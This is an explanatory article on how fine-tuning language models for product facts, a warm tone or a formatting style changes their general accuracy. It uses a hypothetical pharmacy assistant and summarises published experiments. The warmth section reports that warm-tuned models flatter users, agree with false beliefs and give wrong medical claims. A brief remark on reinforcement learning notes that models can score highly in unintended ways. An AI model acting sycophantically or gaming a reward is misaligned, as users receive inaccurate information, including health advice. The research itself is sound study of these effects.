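# Trade-offs between accuracy and tone or formatting in fine-tuned language models

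## Facts, tone and format in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, for a narrower purpose. A company that wants an assistant for its customers usually takes an existing chat model and trains it on examples of the answers it wants. Those answers may contain facts about the company's products, use its tone of voice, or follow a layout that suits its website. The model generally learns at least part of what the examples show. Its answers to questions the examples didn't cover often change too, and a developer who tests only the new material will not notice.

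### How developers fine-tune a chat model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. After pretraining, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on what comes after pretraining, gives the example of a model that reads a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Further training on questions paired with answers turns such a model into an assistant. When a company then trains that assistant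 for its own purposes, the version it started from is called the *initial model*.

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with the answer the model ought to give, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. A chat template, which is a fixed set of markers, shows the model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. At each position in the answer the model sees the prompt and the answer so far, assigns its probabilities, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually comes next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single example, in the form that Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, use, it is

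loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer, and T is the number of tokens in that answer. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.05 adds about 3. After each batch of examples the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining uses the same loss. One difference, as Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and does not learn to predict what customers ask.

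That formula treats facts, tone and formatting the same way. It sums one term per token, and the term for "No" has the same form as the term for "sorry" or for a bullet mark. The size of each term depends on how improbable the token was under the model. If the initial model would have opened with a full sentence and the example opens with a bullet, the bullet alone produces a large error and a large change to the weights. Every example therefore demonstrates content, length, politeness and layout together, along with what to leave out.

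Developers can let training adjust all the weights (full-parameter training) or only a small addition to them, commonly through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, named after the paper *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes each original matrix (table) of weights, W, and adds a correction, called an adapter, that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. By the counting rule in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), thin matrices with a width of 8 (the rank) together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. Developers often choose a higher rank. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained rank-64 adapters that held between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters.

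Even a small adapter affects the model's answers to a wide range of questions. The model adds BA to W for every query, whether or not the customer is asking about a product, unless the developer builds a way to switch the adapter off.

Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and the training program makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. A program can supply the reward where it can check the answer, as with a sum. For qualities such as warmth or helpfulness, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of answers between which people have stated a preference. The standard version, which Lambert sets out, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

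P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. SFT gives the model a specific answer to copy, while a reward only ranks the answers the model writes, so the model can score highly in ways the developer didn't intend. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model, measured as KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another).

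### One question answered three ways

Suppose a company called Halden Pharmacies wants an assistant for its website. Its developer starts from a general chat model and prepares several thousand customer questions with short, factual answers about Halden's products. A copywriter makes the answers sound warm to match the house style, and a designer asks for bullet points because most customers read the answers on a phone. After the launch, customers ask about products, as expected, but they also ask ordinary health questions, such as whether antibiotics help with a cold, what a rash might be, or how to get a toddler to swallow a tablet.

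*Domain data* are examples that teach the facts or tasks of one subject. The three kinds of example are easiest to compare on a single question, such as whether a customer can take paracetamol with Halden Night Syrup, an invented cold remedy.

| Kind of data | Example answer | What the developer means it to show | What it shows as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain data | "No. Halden Night Syrup already contains paracetamol." | The syrup's ingredients | A seven-word answer with no advice on what to do instead |
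| Tone data | "Oh no, colds are the worst! I'd leave the paracetamol out tonight, as the syrup already has some in it. Feel better soon!" | Friendliness | Sympathy ahead of the answer, and a soft "I'd leave it out" in place of "no" |
| Format data | "• Together: no • Reason: both contain paracetamol • Next step: ask our pharmacist" | A layout that fits a phone | Fragments, with no room for an explanation |

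All three answers are correct and adequate for this question. The habits in the last column matter when they also appear in answers to an *ordinary query*, meaning a question from everyday use that the fine-tuning was not supposed to affect. For example, a seven-word answer is enough for a question about an ingredient but too short for a parent who describes a rash.

Changing the tone can also change the content more directly than the paracetamol example suggests. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) prints one chatbot reply about pineapple on pizza in ten tones. The plain reply and its formal and informal versions all mention that some people like the combination and others find it clashing. The sycophantic version, which flatters the user and agrees with whatever he believes, calls the topping "a stroke of pure genius" and leaves out the people who dislike it. The omission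 is harmless here, but a pharmacy's copywriter who makes an answer more cheerful might drop a warning in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues reject a firm line between teaching a model facts and teaching it a style, though many developers assume one exists and the usual advice is to fine-tune for style and supply facts by other means. A model can learn to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to speak as an athlete who plays for England at the World Cup, and then to speak as if England had won. By the last step, it has in effect learned a claim about the world. Zhao and colleagues do acknowledge a large difference in how much the model must learn. They estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, while the set of Wikipedia articles they used for comparison requires the model to learn hundreds of separate facts.

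The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis takes a contrary view, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects the format in which it responds to users. If that were strictly true, Halden could add warmth and bullets without any risk to what the model knows. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong in general, because later training can greatly change performance on hard reasoning tasks. He allows that light fine-tuning for a special purpose may come closer to drawing out what the model already learned. Even if the hypothesis were true, Halden would still have reason to check the model's formatting, because a model that has kept all its knowledge can still answer a health question in a poor format.

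Training on one kind of data can disturb what a language model learned from another because the model uses a single set of weights for both. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect for facts in a very small model of memory. The small model looks up each fact by an internal representation of its subject, and these representations partly overlap. A training step on a new fact therefore also shifts the model's internal state for every old fact, in proportion to the overlap. The shifts mostly cancel when the new examples pull in different directions, and add up when they all pull the same way. The derivation covers only facts, but the shifts from a habit that runs through thousands of examples, such as opening with a bullet, would probably add up too.

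### Three things that look like lost accuracy

Suppose Halden's developer gives the initial model and the tuned model the same test of general health questions, and the tuned model scores lower. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair. The most obvious is that the model has lost some medical knowledge.

Fine-tuning may change the weights so much that the model actually loses a fact and no longer gives the right answer, however the question is phrased. For example, it might tell a customer that antibiotics will clear up a cold, and say so again when she rewords the question or asks it to reason step by step. The developer would then have to teach the model the fact again or go back to an earlier version.

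The model may also still have the knowledge but no longer express it. The tuned model answers the same question with "Try Halden Night Syrup!" because it was trained to give short answers that name a product. When asked separately what antibiotics act on and what causes a cold, it correctly answers bacteria and a virus. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, called this pattern spurious forgetting and proposed that many drops in performance are cases of it. A different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can be enough to restore the ability. Palit and colleagues point out that an accuracy score taken at one moment cannot show whether knowledge is hidden or erased. Researchers commonly use *forgetting* for both.

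Finally, a grader may miss a correct answer or mark it down. Most large tests rely on a program to pick the final answer out of the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that one right answer to a sum can appear as 18, $18, 18.0 or a sentence that ends in 18. A program written to match one form may reject the others, while a more permissive program may pick up a number from the middle of the working. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) report that their own scoring program marked all 400 answers in one test condition as wrong. Each contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the program had kept as part of the answer.

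Fine-tuning for tone or format makes this kind of error more likely because it deliberately changes the form of answers. If Halden's test requires a reply to begin with "Yes" or "No", a warm model that begins with "Oh, poor you!" fails whatever it then says about the medicine. Human graders and grading models make a similar error, since a grader who rewards completeness will mark down a correct seven-word answer.

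Some researchers count wrong answers separately from answers their program could not extract. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) does this, but treats both as incorrect in its accuracy figure. That can be a fair choice. If Halden's app has to read an answer by machine to display it, an unreadable answer is a real failure for the customer, but it is not evidence that the model knows less medicine. The customer with the cold cannot tell whether knowledge has been erased or hidden, but the developer needs to know which it is to judge whether an easy repair might work.

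### Register and surface cues

So far the model has changed while the question stayed fixed, but customers ask the same question in many ways. A *register* is the variety of language that a situation calls for, such as formal wording in a letter to a doctor or casual wording in a text to a friend. Linguists disagree about where one register ends and the next begins, but some cases are clear. A customer could ask whether antibiotics work against a cold in three different registers, and the medical answer would be no each time. "Are antibiotics effective against the common cold?" is formal, "will antibiotics sort this cold out or nah" is casual, and "Please, my daughter gets married on Saturday and I can't stop coughing, tell me antibiotics will fix this cold" is emotional.

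A *surface cue* is any feature of a prompt's wording or layout that does not change the right answer. Many are matters of register, such as slang, pleading or a formal greeting. Others have little to do with register, such as a missing question mark, a spelling mistake typical of someone who learned English late, or a question pasted in as a numbered list. "Answer in one sentence" is not a surface cue, because it changes what a good answer is. Emotional messages can also contain facts that change the right answer, as when a panicked customer writes that she has already taken twelve tablets. A practical test is whether a competent pharmacist would give the same information with and without the feature, though she might reasonably speak more gently to a frightened customer.

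Halden's training questions probably resemble one another. If nearly all of them are short and name a product, the model may learn to associate its new style with those surface cues. It would then give clipped, bulleted answers to short questions but answer long, rambling ones much as the model did before fine-tuning. Behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues is called *conditional behaviour*, and a test written entirely in one style can miss it.

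### What the developer has to find out

Before Halden puts the assistant in front of customers, its developer needs answers to these questions:

- Do answers to ordinary health questions get worse after the fine-tuning, and is the cause the product facts, the warm wording, the bullets or some combination?
- If accuracy falls after the warm rewriting, is warmth itself to blame, as some researchers claim, or would any further training on the same conversations have done the same damage?
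- Has the model lost the knowledge, stopped expressing it, or given correct answers that the test could not read?
- Does the change appear for every customer, or mainly for those whose questions look like the training examples?
- Do people who write casually, in distress or in a second language get less accurate information than people who write like the author of the test?
- Which changes to the data or the training method would prevent the damage, and how much product knowledge or warmth would Halden give up for them?

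## Adding domain facts: why ordinary answers become shorter and less accurate

A developer who adds product facts to a model isn't trying to change how it writes. Shi and colleagues measured how such training affects everything else the model does. They fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) separately on two subjects, producing six tuned models. The engineering facts came from technical documents on energy and related fields. The biomedical facts came from articles published between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models. For each subject, they trained each model for one pass over 9,600 question-answer pairs.

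Training raised the share of confirmed right answers by 15 points on average across 512 questions that asked about the taught facts in new words. SmolLM3 rose from 16% to 37% on the biomedical questions, but the same training lowered its score on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, from 71% to 9%.

Shi and colleagues ran five general tests on each model before and after the training:

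| Test | What the model has to do | Average change (pp) | Range over the six tuned models (pp) | Median answer in words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190, 20 |
| MATH-500 | Solve mathematics problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242, 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Solve 27 kinds of reasoning task | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122, 54 |
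| HumanEval+ | Write a function that passes a set of tests | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46, 23 |
| MMLU | Choose among given options in 57 subjects | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | No written answer |

Accuracy on the four tests that required written answers fell by an average of 35 percentage points. Some individual drops were much larger. For example, SmolLM3 solved just over half of the programming problems before its biomedical training and none afterwards. The subsets were small (64 programming problems and 100 mathematics problems), so any one figure could be off by several points, but that can't explain average drops this large.

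### From short examples to short answers everywhere

In one IFEval prompt, the task is to write an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. Before the biomedical training, SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. Afterward, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the training answers. The domain answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the initial models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Each example therefore taught the model to stop after a sentence or so, as well as teaching it a fact. The chat template marks a question about a drug trial and a request for a letter in the same way, and nothing in the 9,600 examples indicates that only biomedical answers should be short, so the model also answers other requests briefly.

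Short answers do the most harm on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer right. A language model does much of a long calculation in its own text, because each step it writes becomes input for predicting the next. A model that cuts its solutions from 242 words to 42 has dropped most of those steps and has to produce the result almost directly from the question. The tuned models answered BBH questions at less than half the initial length, even though the prompts included three worked examples with the reasoning written out. Many instructions also require longer answers, such as those that ask for two versions of an answer or a set of titled sections.

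The lowercase letter doesn't quite fit this explanation. Eight lowercase words would have met the requirement, but the tuned model used a capital P. It seems to have copied the look of an ordinary factual sentence as well as its length.

### How much of the damage is due to length

Shi and colleagues compared 60 models, tuned from three initial models with ten training methods. They ranked the models by how much of the initial answer length each had kept, and again by how much of the initial accuracy. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Spearman rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) of 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on BBH. This doesn't prove that short answers cause the errors, because a gentler training method will keep both length and accuracy closer to where they started, which could produce much the same correlation without one causing the other.

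On IFEval, tuning hurt compliance with instructions about format and required phrases more than with instructions about length. The pass rate fell from 59% to 48% on length, from 90% to 35% on format, such as sections or lists, and from 90% to 13% on required opening or closing phrases. Brevity alone doesn't explain this, since a closing phrase takes few words. The tuned models presumably left it out because no training answer had ended with anything similar.

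Single questions show a similar pattern. Among BBH questions that the initial model had answered correctly, the models with standard fine-tuning failed 95% of the time when their answer was under a quarter of the initial length. They still failed 27% of the time when the answer stayed close to the initial length, and shortening can't explain those errors. Across all 60 models, answers that were more than a quarter longer than the original also failed more often than answers of about the same length. Shi and colleagues conclude that any departure from the initial model's way of answering carries a risk, and that shortening is the most common departure. When the training also included general answers from a public dataset, the mathematics solutions kept their full length, but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points.

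The two subjects allow a rough comparison of the effects of answer length. By the paper's token counts, the biomedical answers averaged about 22 tokens and the engineering answers about 37. Scores across all five tests fell by an average of 33 points after the biomedical training and 23 after the engineering training. This would fit with shorter examples doing more harm, but Qwen3-4B lost about 20 points in both cases, and the subjects differ in much besides length.

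Shi and colleagues did not train the same model on short and long versions of the same facts, which would have tested the effect of length directly. Their closest evidence comes from Self-Rewrite, a method in which the initial model rewrites each domain answer in its own words before training, with the correct answer in view. The rewritten answers averaged between 40 and 142 tokens, depending on the model and subject. Training on them cut the average fall from 28 points to 12, but the models learned somewhat less (13 points on the new questions, against 15). Because the rewriting changed both the wording and the length, the results don't show which of them helped. Length is probably a large part of the cause, at least for mathematics and reasoning, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the whole cause.

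### Abilities lost or left unused

MMLU scores hardly changed because Shi and colleagues used likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. The models never had to write anything, so a habit of terse answers couldn't lower their scores. The stable scores suggest that the models still held most of the general knowledge they started with.

That agrees with an older account of forgetting. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt, and that the abilities themselves may survive. On this view, SmolLM3 can still write a letter, but after fine-tuning on 9,600 factual questions, it treats a request for one as another question to answer in a single sentence.

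On BBH, the scoring program could not extract a result from 96 of the initial models' 1,620 answers (6%) across the six settings. After fine-tuning, that number rose to 721 (45%). Correct answers fell from 1,154 to 571, while readable wrong answers fell slightly, from 370 to 328. Nearly all of the measured loss therefore appears as answers the program couldn't read. Some of these may have contained the right result, but the counts don't show how many. Among the answers the program could read, 76% were right before fine-tuning and 64% after. These answers may not cover the same questions in both cases, but the drop is hard to attribute to the program alone.

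Shi and colleagues also found that they could prevent most of the damage by including the model's own general answers in the training. This shows that adding new facts doesn't have to reduce general ability, but not that a model already damaged by ordinary fine-tuning retains its old abilities.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also lower knowledge scores. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors. Qwen3-4B rose from 53.5% to 83.5% on multiple-choice questions about these authors, but its score fell by 19.6 points on MMLU, the knowledge test, and by 9.4 on IFEval, the instruction test. Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern, losing 3.6 points on MMLU and 21.7 on IFEval. On this evidence, it would be a mistake for developers to assume from Shi and colleagues'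 results alone that MMLU scores will stay steady.

Prashant and colleagues explain the damage by the size of the training steps, without reference to answer length. They derive an upper limit on how much one step can raise the model's loss on old tasks:

increase in old-task loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, L is the model's current loss on the batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The formula gives only an upper limit on forgetting, and actual forgetting may be well below it. Names and dates the model has never seen produce a high loss, so the limit is highest for batches full of them. Still, the same data did much less harm at a lower learning rate. Qwen3-4B's MMLU score fell by 3.2 points and its IFEval score rose by 3.1, although it reached only 65.8% on the author questions. If the form of the answers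 alone decided the damage, the learning rate would have mattered less.

### Why new facts can spoil old ones

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from training on facts that are new to the model, whatever the length of the answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. Once a model has learned them, it gives more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of this harm.

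Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated novelty from form more cleanly. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught models some of these facts in a round of pretraining and withheld others, so they knew exactly which facts were new to each model. Then they fine-tuned the models on short questions and answers. Every fact was familiar to the comparison model, while each of the other models met one kind of fact, such as the field of study, that was entirely new to it.

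Training on the new facts cut accuracy on familiar facts of the same kind by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other kinds of fact and on real questions drawn from Wikidata. Terseness can't explain this loss, because both sets of training answers had the same short form, and Dang and colleagues report no case in which a model gave the right answer in the wrong format. They ran their main experiments on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters but checked key results on models of up to 32 billion.

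The mix of new and familiar facts mattered more than the total number of new ones. When Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the familiar examples of one kind of fact with new ones, accuracy declined slowly until the new facts made up the majority, then dropped sharply. Even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy when they removed the familiar examples of that kind.

They found a likely reason in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. If a model gives little weight to the name in "What major did … study?", it will produce a plausible major, whether or not it is the right one. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, even when the meaning was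 different.

This result is awkward for Halden because every fact about its own syrup is new to the model. "Can I take Halden Night Syrup with paracetamol?" is worded much like "Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?", and a plausible but wrong guess on the second question could hurt somebody.

Researchers still disagree about whether such errors mean the model has lost knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute them to knowledge degrading during training, which is closer to erasure than the account of Kotha and colleagues. Dang and colleagues found that a small amount of familiar material late in training repaired much of the damage, which fits better with the model having stopped using the knowledge. The model may lose some facts and only stop using others.

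### The format that makes facts stick

A developer could train on the product leaflets instead of short question-answer pairs. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. After they trained a model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events from after its pretraining data ended, it correctly answered 11% of exam questions about them.

To find out why, they trained nearly 700 models on facts in different formats and gave each model six kinds of test. Accuracy was highest when the training format resembled the test format. This fits the usual pattern, since models usually do worse under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differs from their training data. But models trained on question-answer pairs did well on almost every test. They were even better than models trained on articles at filling in a missing sentence in an article. All formats had roughly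 the same amount of text per fact, so a lack of text can't explain why training on articles worked less well.

The exception was questions that required the model to use a fact as one step in a reasoning problem. Training on worked reasoning did best on these and plain question-answer pairs did poorly, but no format did well. The worked examples also prepared the model less well for direct questions. Halden's model might correctly state that the syrup contains paracetamol and still fail to use that fact when a customer mentions two other medicines.

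Numbers were harder to teach than other facts. The tuned models usually gave a wrong figure of the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors where the training data had 578. In a dose, such an error is worse than an absurd one because people are less likely to notice it. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000.

Zhao and colleagues measured whether models retained the facts, but not how their ordinary answers changed. The question-answer format teaches facts best, but the examples in this study were often a single sentence long, much like the ones that made the models of Shi and colleagues terse. Developers can choose to write longer answers.

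### What to decide when writing domain answers

Halden should keep the question-answer form and make each answer about as long as the initial model's answer to the same question. For the paracetamol question, that might be "No. Halden Night Syrup already contains paracetamol, and taking both could put you over the daily limit. If you have already taken both, check the amounts on the labels and speak to a pharmacist." The fact comes first because the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model recalls a fact less reliably when the training text buries it among other material. A question that needs only one sentence can have a one-sentence answer, provided that the data also contain questions that need more.

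The initial model can draft these longer answers if the developer supplies the correct fact, but somebody has to check the drafts. When Shi and colleagues inspected 192 rewritten answers that contained numbers, 14 had lost at least one number. Another rewrite contained an invented full name for a technical abbreviation that the source did not explain.

If customers will ask whether they can combine products, the training data should include worked answers to those questions as well as direct questions and answers about ingredients. For each kind of product fact, the data should also include familiar facts of the same kind that the initial model already gets right, such as the ingredients of common remedies. It is better not to train the model on doses. Halden's app can look up the current dose and put it in the prompt, which also avoids retraining the model whenever a label changes.

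## Adding a warm tone: what it does to factual accuracy

Halden's copywriter adds sympathy to the answers and no new facts. If a model could learn a tone separately from everything else, training on her versions would leave it giving the same information in kinder words. Two research groups have tested whether that happens. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained on warm answers made more factual errors, and concluded that the warmth was probably to blame. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that training on the same kind of conversations does much of the damage even when nobody changes the tone. (They are a different group from Shi, Kou and Zhou, who ran the experiments on domain facts.)

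### How the warm models were made and tested

Ibrahim and colleagues call a model warm if its answers lead users to infer good intentions, such as friendliness and trustworthiness. They took conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. After filtering out offensive material, they sorted the conversations into six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and technical help, and sampled equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers.

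GPT-4o then rewrote every answer. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the prompt, which asked for the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend. It told GPT-4o to validate feelings, offer reassurance and use "we", but also to keep every fact, leave code and equations unchanged, and add little length. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, which is too few to reliably catch occasional errors. If one in 50 of all the rewrites had lost a fact, a sample of that size would miss every such case more than a third of the time.

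The researchers trained five models on the warm answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They tuned the four open models using LoRA adapters of rank 8, a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, and tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training ran for ten passes over the data, but the answers stopped getting much warmer after the second, so the researchers tested the versions saved after that pass. Their automatic warmth score compares how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" with how probable it is after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the tuned models warmer.

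Of the four tests, TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite a popular misconception, and MedQA has medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as if a relative were asking ("My brother, a 15-year-old…"). The researchers drew 500 questions from each of these three. The fourth test, Disinfo, has 125 questions about conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded each answer with the right and wrong answers in view. The researchers told it to grade leniently and count an answer as right if any part agreed with the correct one. Two authors also graded 235 of the answers, and GPT-4o's grades matched theirs 90% and 86% of the time.

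### How much accuracy fell on plain questions

Errors rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate, using a regression that allows for differences between tests and between models, that warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. The initial models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test, so the average relative increase in errors was about 60%.

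Some of the errors would matter to someone seeking medical advice. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary page for its study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

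The average hides large differences between models. The preprint gives each model's accuracy on plain questions, averaged over the four tests, and also its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

| Model | Plain questions, before and after (%) | Change (pp) | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7, 70.5 | −0.25 | 63.8, 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9, 87.8 | −4.09 | 84.3, 82.2 |
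| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.5, 73.7 | −4.76 | 83.4, 83.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.7, 73.0 | −9.69 | 81.7, 82.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0, 67.9 | −15.11 | 70.5, 70.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points. The simple average of the five losses is 6.8 points, or 4.7 without Mistral-Small.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small reaches that range, and Qwen-2.5-32B falls just short. The upper end comes from harder conditions. When the user sounded sad and stated a false belief, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 27.5 points. For developers, the 7.43 figure is the better guide to how warmth training affects accuracy on ordinary factual questions.

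In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate", which presents a drop in percentage points as a percentage. At worst, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% of its initial accuracy. On plain questions, the five models lost about 8% of their initial accuracy on average.

### Checks for other causes

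The models could have made more errors because fine-tuning had damaged their general abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with MMLU and with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found little change on either. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as they had before fine-tuning.

Mistral-Small is the most telling case, which lost 15 points on plain questions and none on MMLU. It seems to have kept its knowledge but used less of it when it wrote freely. Llama-3.1-8B shows the reverse, with a clear loss on MMLU and almost none on plain questions. So the drop in accuracy on the four tests can't, in general, have the same cause as the drop on MMLU.

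Shorter answers explain little of the accuracy loss from warmth training, though they caused much of the loss in the experiments on domain facts. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the initial models. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character gap accounts for roughly half a point. Controlling for length in the regression reduces the effect of warmth training from 7.43 points to 6.99. This is a statistical adjustment, not an experiment, but the difference in length is small enough that a better method would probably not change the conclusion.

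To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" answers, which GPT-4o had made direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across all conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the initial models' to 13 points below. Error rates changed little for Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o and fell for Llama-3.1-70B. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

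According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. This strengthens the comparison in one respect, because any fact dropped in the warm rewriting would be missing from the cold version too. Missing facts therefore can't easily explain why the warm models did worse.

### The same conversations with the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues thought the study lacked an obvious comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with unchanged answers. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made several versions of it. The no-tone version keeps ChatGPT's original answers. For the warm version, a language model rewrote the answers using Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. Another version matches the tone to the kind of request, which is more a way to prevent the problem than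 a test of its cause. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and a variant of Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning, which they call DeepSeek-R1.

With a no-tone control, the loss divides into two parts:

total change = change from the corpus + change from the tone

warm − initial = (no-tone − initial) + (warm − no-tone)

The corpus is the body of conversations used for training. Its share of the change includes everything that fine-tuning on those conversations does when nobody rewrites the answers. On TriviaQA, the division comes out as follows:

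| Model | Initial (%) | No-tone (%) | Warm (%) | From the corpus (pp) | From the tone (pp) | Total (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 64 | 60 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 49 | 45 | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 | −14 | +9 | −5 |

The total loss is similar in all three models, between 5 and 9 points, but the shares due to the warm tone and to fine-tuning on the original answers differ. The tone causes most of the loss in Llama and about half of it in Qwen3. In DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuning on the original answers causes far more of the loss than the tone does. Comparing only the initial and warm models would have made warmth look responsible for the whole loss in every case.

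The 4-point tone effects are close to what chance could produce. A score near 50% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. The comparison between two versions is somewhat more precise because both answer the same questions, and only the questions that just one version gets right affect the difference. If d is the share of such questions, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(d/500), which is 3.4 points when d is 15% and 4.4 points when d is 25%. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues don't report d. Rounding the scores to whole percentages adds as much as one more point of uncertainty. The effects of −14 and +9 points for DeepSeek-R1 are well outside these margins.

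The +9 needs an explanation, since sympathetic wording can't have taught a model trivia. The rewriting may have changed more than the tone. ShareGPT's original answers come from 2023 or earlier. A newer model's rewrites could be closer to what DeepSeek-R1 would have written, in which case training on them would change its weights less. If so, the "tone" column also includes the effect of a different author, and the effect of tone alone could be more negative than the table shows.

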